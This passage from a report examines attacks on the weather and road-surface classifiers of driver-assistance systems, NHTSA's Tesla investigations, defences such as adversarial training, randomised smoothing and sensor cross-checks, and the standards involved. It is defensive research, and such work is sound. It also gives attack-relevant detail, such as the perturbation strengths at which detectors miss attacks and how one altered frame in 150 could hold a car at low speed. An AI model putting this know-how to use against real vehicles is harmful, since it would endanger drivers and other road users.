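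In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the false braking or slowing associated with them, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Tesla's answer could show how a wrong visibility estimate affects a car's speed, which no public document yet does.

### The position in late 2026

NHTSA's letter contains 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the details of each crash, changes to the software and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the requests about thresholds, error counts and the change from red to yellow. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash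 in mid-October, described the investigation as still under way.

Tesla's public statements have been more confident than its dealings with NHTSA would suggest. The agency quotes a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one in which Elon Musk claimed that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each statement is accurate. It also asks for the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

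On 21 November 2026 Tesla announced that it had started releasing version 15 of FSD, initially to drivers in its early-access programme. The release notes reproduced by Teslarati include an item on speed in bad weather, but they don't give the size of the change or mention degradation detection. Tesla also lists better avoidance of deep standing water, which would need some recognition of the road's condition, though not necessarily a road-surface label. Another listed change is less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. That could matter in fog or glare, because an attentive driver is the main protection when the car gives no warning.

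### Braking without a reason

A car that mistakes a clear view for fog, or a dry road for a snowy one, might slow down unnecessarily. The largest public record of needless braking in Teslas is an NHTSA inquiry into the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. No published finding links this braking to a weather or road-surface label, so the inquiry is evidence only of the effects of needless braking.

The agency opened it in February 2022 after 354 complaints, when it estimated that 416,000 cars were affected, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). The closing document of June 2026, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, with no crashes or injuries. Nearly all the incidents appear in Tesla's own records. (The figures from the separate sources add up to more than the total, presumably because some incidents appear in several.)

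Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives NHTSA's reasons for closing the case. The braking didn't shorten the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision, or move cars sideways in their lanes. Tesla had also released software updates in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the inquiry opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. These figures must cover a narrower set of reports than the 25,900.

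| | FSD in poor visibility | Unexpected braking |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry opened | October 2024 | February 2022 |
| Status | Under way in October 2026 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Vehicles | About 3.2 million | 695,000 |
| Recorded incidents | Nine crashes, with six more incidents under review | About 25,900 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Did the system misjudge visibility? | Yes, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed | Not established |

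The contrast fits the calculation that a driver following at a normal distance can usually cope when the car ahead slows needlessly. But the first inquiry counts only crashes, so it was bound to look worse. The second includes any report of unexpected braking, and most of those reports would never have reached NHTSA if it hadn't asked Tesla for its records. An attacker could also choose a moment when another vehicle was following too closely, whereas the natural errors happened in whatever traffic was present.

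### Whether crash records would reveal an attack

NHTSA describes glare and airborne matter in the nine crashes, and its investigation documents don't mention possible tampering. This is only weak evidence that no one has attacked a car's weather or road-surface recognition on a public road, because most successful attacks would probably not lead to a crash investigation. Running the wipers on dry glass or driving too slowly usually annoys the driver without causing a crash.

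Even a crash wouldn't settle whether an attack had occurred. If an attacker hid fog from a car's classifier and the car then hit a lorry, investigators would find a foggy road, a camera-only system and no warning. NHTSA already has records of similar crashes with natural causes. A sticker on the lens or a display beside the road might show up in the car's video, but a change of one or two steps in each pixel value would be invisible to a viewer. Compression could also erase that change from the recording, and the recording would never contain it if the car saved the video before the attacker altered the image.

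Even basic facts about a crash can be hard to establish, such as whether the driving software was on. When a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, the main evidence that FSD was on came from the driver, who reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep. Digital Trends notes that the car's data logs could show what the system was doing.

Crash reports may also be late or missing. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In the visibility investigation, Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting.

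The public sees less than NHTSA does. In 2025, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of one entire answer, so no public version exists (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). In March 2026, it sought the same protection for material on eight more incidents (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). A federal judge then ruled on a Washington Post request for Tesla safety records, finding that software versions and crash narratives qualify as confidential (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). The judge was not persuaded that releasing data on the operational design domain would cause harm. Those data could help to show whether a car was driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise the problem of redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or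 FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Finding no attacks in these records would be weak evidence that none had happened. If there had been ten attacks, each with a 5 per cent chance of leaving a record that someone recognised as an attack, the chance of finding no record would still be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The attacker's practical difficulties, such as getting into the car's computer or keeping a pattern in the camera's view, are a better reason to doubt that attacks happen on public roads than the lack of a recorded case.

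## Defences and the evidence for them

Engineers can defend weather and road-surface recognition by training the network differently, checking for altered images while the car is driving, or comparing the network's label with evidence from other sensors. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on other tasks. Many tests also leave out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the perturbation to get past it, so the defences tested may work only against attackers who don't know about them.

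### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images instead of ordinary ones. The usual objective comes from the 2018 work by Madry and colleagues that also gave PGD its name:

min_w average₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ J_w(x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here w stands for the network's weights, and J_w is the loss that PGD tries to raise. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the engineer's. In practice, training alternates between them:

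1. Run a few steps of PGD on each image in a batch, using the current weights.
2. Keep the correct label on the altered image, so that a perturbed photograph of ice still counts as ice.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training, but the trained network runs as fast as any other of its size.

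RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially trained networks by how well they withstand AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained entries with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust entry for each set of images. The last column shows the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all entries for that set, compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

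| Images | Classes | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct labels changed | Average cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% | 8.5 points |

An ordinary network would probably misclassify nearly every image at these perturbation budgets, so adversarial training works. Attacks on adversarially trained networks still succeed about one time in five on ImageNet, with perturbations that most people wouldn't notice. The newest network Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

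AutoAttack isn't tailored to any particular defence. The project's description, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, calls for adaptive attacks as well, so that new defences don't become fitted to one test. The lack of tailoring matters less for adversarial training than for most defences, because the trained network has no extra component to bypass and an attacker with the weights can compute its gradients as usual.

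There may be no published tests of adversarial training on a weather or road-surface classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes adversarial training with PGD for a related task, in which networks label each pixel of an off-road scene.

The ImageNet result is a better guide to road surfaces than the CIFAR results because ImageNet images are closer in size to road-surface images. Under the square-root law of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the same perturbation budget would move the scores of an RSCD patch about 9 times as far as those of a CIFAR image, but only 1.3 times as far as those of a 224-by-224 ImageNet image. But five surface labels should be easier to defend than 1,000 object classes, because fewer wrong labels lie close to the correct one.

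The loss of ordinary accuracy could be a serious objection to adversarial training. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) varied a setting that controls the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. In both network designs tested, ordinary accuracy fell as robust accuracy rose. RoadFormer's accuracy on five surface labels is 96.5 per cent. If adversarial training lowered that by 8 percentage points, the classifier would make more than three times as many mistakes on every drive, even if no attack ever occurred.

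A designer could reduce this drawback by defending only against the dangerous errors. In the inner step, PGD would look only for perturbations that make the road seem to have more grip than it has, such as those that change "ice" to "dry". The network could then stay sensitive to perturbations that make the road seem to have less grip. This proposal has no published test.

Adversarial training on small perturbations also offers limited protection against visible changes to the scene. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates natural damage to traffic signs. Adversarial training made the attack considerably less effective, but about half the attempts still succeeded on one of the datasets.

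### Training on noise, blur and fog

Some papers use "adversarial" or "robustness" training to mean a milder method, which adds common distortions to the training images without optimising them against the network. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested 32 such distortions, including noise, blur, fog, snow, black patches and altered colours. They increased the intensity of each in five steps, until they could barely make out the scene themselves.

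One study used a segmentation network and DAVE-2, an end-to-end network that controls steering and throttle in a simulator. After measuring how much the networks' performance dropped, the researchers trained both a little further on distorted images and tested them in simulated weather.

| Simulated weather | Segmentation score before | Segmentation score after | Drives completed before | Drives completed after |
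|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | Not tested | Not tested | 35% | 78% |

(The paper also reports a rise from 5 to 85 per cent in dark, overcast weather. Its other percentages fit 14 test roads, and seven failures on 14 roads would be 50 per cent, so the 5 is probably a misprint.)

The gains in fog and rain are large, but both networks also improved in normal weather, so part of the gain may come from the additional roads and scenes in the extra training. Training a third network further on the same new scenes without distortions would have separated the effect of the scenes from that of the distortions.

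These results don't show whether the network can resist adversarial perturbations, since no one chose the distortions to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a handwritten-digit classifier on images with random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM.

Engineers would also have to change the method before using it for weather classification, because fog changes the correct weather label but not the correct steering angle. If they added fog to an image of a clear scene and kept the label "clear", they would train the classifier to make the dangerous mistake of classifying fog as clear weather.

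### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD and AutoAttack fail. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for small enough changes to the image. The software makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma), and engineers train the network on noisy images so that it can classify them correctly.

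A perturbation δ moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the winning label's share of the vote falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's total length, also called its L2 length. The label is safe as long as this share stays above one half, which gives the certified radius:

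R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. The proof covers every perturbation with an L2 length below 0.58, so none of these can change the label, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and adapts to it.

An L2 length of 0.58 is very small for an image the size of an RSCD patch. Changing all 259,200 values by one 8-bit step, the smallest change an attacker can make to every value of a stored image, gives a length of √259,200 / 255, or 2.0, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee covers a change of 0.29 of a step to every value, which rounding would erase, or a one-step change to about 22,000 values. It also covers a change of 148 steps to a single value, because a given L2 length allows larger changes per value when fewer values change.

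A perturbation outside the radius may still fail to change the prediction, since the guarantee gives only a lower limit on robustness. Extending the radius to 2.0 with the same p would require σ = 0.86, or 219 of the 255 steps between black and white. Noise that strong would hide the texture that separates wet asphalt from dry. Even σ = 0.25 is 64 steps, which might make the classifier much less accurate at telling the two apart.

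The vote is also slow. The software needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same label to establish with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99. Nolte and colleagues' network took 94 milliseconds per image, so one frame would take 65 seconds. Newer hardware can process many copies at once, but each certified label would still take hundreds of times the usual computation.

The certificate is more useful if it only has to rule out dangerous errors. For example, if 70 per cent of the copies of a snowy patch are labelled "fresh snow", 29.9 per cent "melted snow" or "ice", and 0.1 per cent "dry", the radius for "fresh snow" is only 0.13. But 99.9 per cent of the copies are labelled as some kind of slippery surface, and the radius for that answer is 0.77. Yang and colleagues count wrong labels in a similar way, and their certified lengths for weather and road-type images are the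 closest published result to a guarantee for these labels.

### Detecting an altered image

A car could also leave the network as it is and look for signs of an attack. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, used a network that estimates depth and also segments the scene. In a normal picture, the outline of a parked car appears as an edge in the image, in the depth map and in the segmentation. An attack tends to spoil this agreement. Their detector works as follows:

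1. Extract the edges from the image, the depth map and the segmentation.
2. Score how similar the edges are for each of the three possible pairs.
3. Compare each score with a threshold set on unaltered images.
4. Raise an alarm if at least two of the three scores are too low.

They set the thresholds so that 5 per cent of unaltered images caused a false alarm. The table gives the share of altered images that the detector caught. The strength is the root-mean-square change per value, probably in steps of 1/255.

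| Change to the image | Dataset | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD against segmentation | KITTI | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| PGD against segmentation | Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD against both tasks and the detector | KITTI | 5% | 8% | 28% | 77% | 96% |
| PGD against both tasks and the detector | Cityscapes | 11% | 38% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
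| Random noise | KITTI | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| Random noise | Cityscapes | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

At strength 1, the detector flagged attacked images hardly more often than clean ones. It became reliable on both datasets only at strength 16. Klingner and colleagues sensibly suggest combining it with a network that resists smaller perturbations. However, a network trained to resist perturbations of 4/255 would leave a gap on KITTI, where the detector still missed 29 per cent of attacks at strength 8.

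False alarms would be a problem in a car. At the system's 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means an average of one every second. The detector also flagged random noise at least as often as PGD attacks at nearly every strength, so a noisy camera at night might trigger it too.

Klingner and colleagues tested the detector against an adaptive attacker who had full access to the network and tried to damage both outputs while keeping the edges consistent. Detection rates hardly changed, and they concluded that the attacker's two goals conflict. This is better evidence than most detectors have. But the detector's edge measure has no usable gradient, so the attack used a smooth substitute, and they tried only two weights for it.

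An attacker who wants a false weather label also has an easier task, because they have no need to disrupt depth or segmentation and could change only the weather classifier's output. The two goals would then no longer conflict. A useful test would run such an attack and measure how often the detector still raised an alarm.

Other monitors check the values of neurons inside the network. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes one that records the lowest and highest values of each neuron in a chosen layer across the training images. If a neuron's values ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 in training and a new frame produces 3.4, the monitor gives a warning.

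In a laboratory test on a small race track, this kind of monitor gave false warnings on 0.62 per cent of normal images, which would be about one every five seconds at 30 frames a second. Cheng reduced the rate to 0.125 per cent by calculating how much each neuron's output could change if every training image changed slightly, and widening the recorded range to match. The monitor still detected unfamiliar scenes, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, about as often as before.

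The wider range makes the monitor less useful against adversarial perturbations. With this range, the monitor provably never gives a warning for an image within a set distance of a training image, and a tiny perturbation of a familiar scene falls within that distance. The test included no attack. Such a monitor is better suited to detecting that a car has left its operational design domain than to detecting an attack.

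### Evidence from the tyres and from sound

Changing the pixels in a camera image cannot change measurements taken at the tyres, so those measurements can serve as a check on the camera. The Tesla wiper patent applies the same principle, using friction on the glass to check the camera's detection of rain.

*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* tests models that use a car's own signals to distinguish snow or ice from dry or damp road. The data come from an electric car on winter tyres, driven for about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. One model uses four quantities measured over four seconds of driving at a time, mainly how much the wheels slip and how quickly that slip changes. It recognised 92 per cent of the snow and ice samples and 98 per cent of the dry and damp ones. A neural network given 13 raw signals recognised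 89 and 99 per cent respectively.

These figures may be too high. The samples start a tenth of a second apart, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so a test sample could share nearly all its data with a training sample, as they acknowledge. They also left out wet roads, partly because tyres behave much the same on wet and dry surfaces in gentle driving. The method therefore can't check for confusion between wet and dry, the pair of labels that small perturbations are most likely to mix up.

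The output also lags by around three seconds because the software smooths it, and a car at 97 km/h covers 81 metres in that time. Slip detection therefore helps in only one of the two situations calculated earlier, where the car is already on snow when an attacker switches the label to "dry". The detector has been indicating snow all along, so the car has good reason not to speed up. If the car is approaching snow on dry asphalt, the detector correctly indicates good grip until it is too late to brake.

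*TTSPD* is a dataset that pairs camera images with measurements from sensors inside the tyre, such as acceleration, pressure and temperature, on asphalt, cement, damaged and water-covered roads. Adding the tyre's acceleration to the images raised the accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, from 92.13 to 93.75 per cent. The gain is small because the images are already good enough in normal conditions. The result doesn't show how the combined network would behave if the image were wrong and the tyre data right, and the dataset has no snow or ice.

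Sound can help too, since tyres are noisier on a wet road. In *SmartRSD*, Tayeb, Khatun and colleagues (2024) used a camera and a microphone to distinguish dry, wet and snowy roads with 94.91 per cent accuracy. They give no figure for sound alone. Their method shows how the weighting of the two sources can undo the benefit of combining them. They initially gave the image 60 per cent of the weight and the sound 40 per cent, then adjusted the weights during training.

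Suppose an attacker makes the camera network give "dry" a probability of 99 per cent on a snowy road, while the sound network gives "snow" 95 per cent and "dry" 3 per cent. With the starting weights, the combined score for "dry" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.61, so the combined system classifies the road as dry even though the sound network is right. A weighted average suits sources that make unintentional errors, but when an attacker can make one source completely confident, the car has to treat disagreement between sources as a warning. The slip-detection paper suggests a similar approach, in which the camera, weather data and vehicle signals each give a separate result and the agreement between them serves as a measure of confidence.

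| Source | Surfaces it has been shown to separate | When it can warn | Tested under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip from vehicle signals | Dry or damp from snow or ice | On the surface, after about 3 seconds | No |
| Tyre sensors with a camera | Asphalt, cement, damaged, water-covered | Tyre data only on the surface | No |
| Sound with a camera | Dry, wet, snow | Sound mostly on the surface | No |

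To warn of snow before the car reaches it, the second source has to sense the road ahead or come from outside the car. Outside sources include weather stations, roadside cameras and reports from vehicles further along the road. Their data can be out of date or too coarse to show a single icy bridge, and an attacker could try to falsify it too.

### Voting over frames

A simple way to use time is to let the car act on the majority label among recent frames. If an attack succeeds on each frame independently with probability q, the chance that it wins at least 8 of 15 frames is

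Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k)·qᵏ·(1 − q)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 15. An attack that works on 30 per cent of frames wins only 5 per cent of the votes. One that works on 60 per cent of frames wins 79 per cent of them, so voting makes a strong attack stronger.

Errors in neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames look alike and even natural errors occur in consecutive frames. An attacker who knows about the vote can optimise one pattern for a whole sequence, as ADvLM does, so voting mainly defeats perturbations prepared for a single image.

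The vote takes 8 frames to register a real change from dry to snow, which is a modest delay. In that time, a car at 97 km/h covers 7 metres if the system produces 30 labels a second, or 20 metres if it produces one every 94 milliseconds. The longer distance is half of the 40-metre warning assumed earlier.

### Slowing down on weak evidence

Since overestimating grip is usually the more dangerous error, a car can treat the two directions differently. It lowers its speed as soon as any source reports a slippery road and raises it only when all sources have agreed for some time. In the simplest version, it uses the lowest friction estimate available:

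μ = min(μ_camera, μ_tyres, μ_weather)

The table applies this rule to four situations where an attacker controls only the camera label. As before, 0.7 stands for dry asphalt and 0.2 for snow.

| Situation | Camera (attacked) | Tyres | Weather data | Friction used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on snow | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Safe speed |
| Snow ahead, known to the weather service | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Safe speed |
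| Snow ahead, unknown to the weather service | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Too fast |
| Dry road throughout | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Needless slowing |

The rule blocks the dangerous attack only where another source reports the snow, and it gives the attacker an easy way to slow the car. Suppose one false "snow" classification lowers the speed, and the sources must then agree for five seconds before it rises again. An attacker can then hold the car at 57 km/h by changing one frame every five seconds, or one in 150, whereas without the rule they would have to change most frames.

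Ordinary mistakes can also slow the car unnecessarily. If any one of three sources can make the car slow down, and each wrongly reports a slippery road 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the car slows needlessly about 3 per cent of the time.

Designers can make forced slowing harder and less harmful. They could require a majority of frames to agree before the car lowers its speed limit, and make the car slow gently. The car could also check each camera label against tyre slip once it reaches the labelled stretch of road. At 97 km/h, it covers the 40 metres in 1.5 seconds, and slip detection takes about three more seconds. Within five seconds, the car would have evidence that the road labelled as snow was dry asphalt.

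An attacker could also exploit this check by causing false "snow" labels on a dry road, so that the car marks its camera as unreliable shortly before it reaches real snow. A car that does so should therefore hand over to the driver or stay at a cautious speed, rather than simply ignore the camera. No published study tests any of these rules against an attacker who knows how the rule works.

Safety systems that act after perception has failed add another layer of protection, but they depend on tyre grip. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested such systems in simulations of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. With road friction cut to 50 per cent, they prevented about as many hazards as at normal friction. At 25 per cent, which represents an icy road, they did much worse against attacks on the car's steering.

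### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A typical case is a classifier that mistakes a smudge for rain. The standard calls for manufacturers to identify conditions, such as glare or heavy rain, that could trigger these hazards, to test the known conditions, and to look for unknown ones. It does not cover cybersecurity threats.

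ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, control over the training and test data, verification, monitoring after release, and a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

Deliberate attacks come under UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, put protections in place and test them before approval, and monitor for attacks afterwards. The regulation's annex of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A display or lens sticker that fools a camera seems to fit the same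 description. The regulation also requires data that would help investigators analyse attempted or successful attacks.

A false "clear" label can therefore fall under ISO 21448 if dirt on the lens causes it and under Regulation 155 if an attacker does. None of the three documents sets a perturbation budget, a maximum attack success rate or a required test for weather and road-surface labels. Manufacturers have to choose these themselves and justify their choices to whoever assesses the vehicle.
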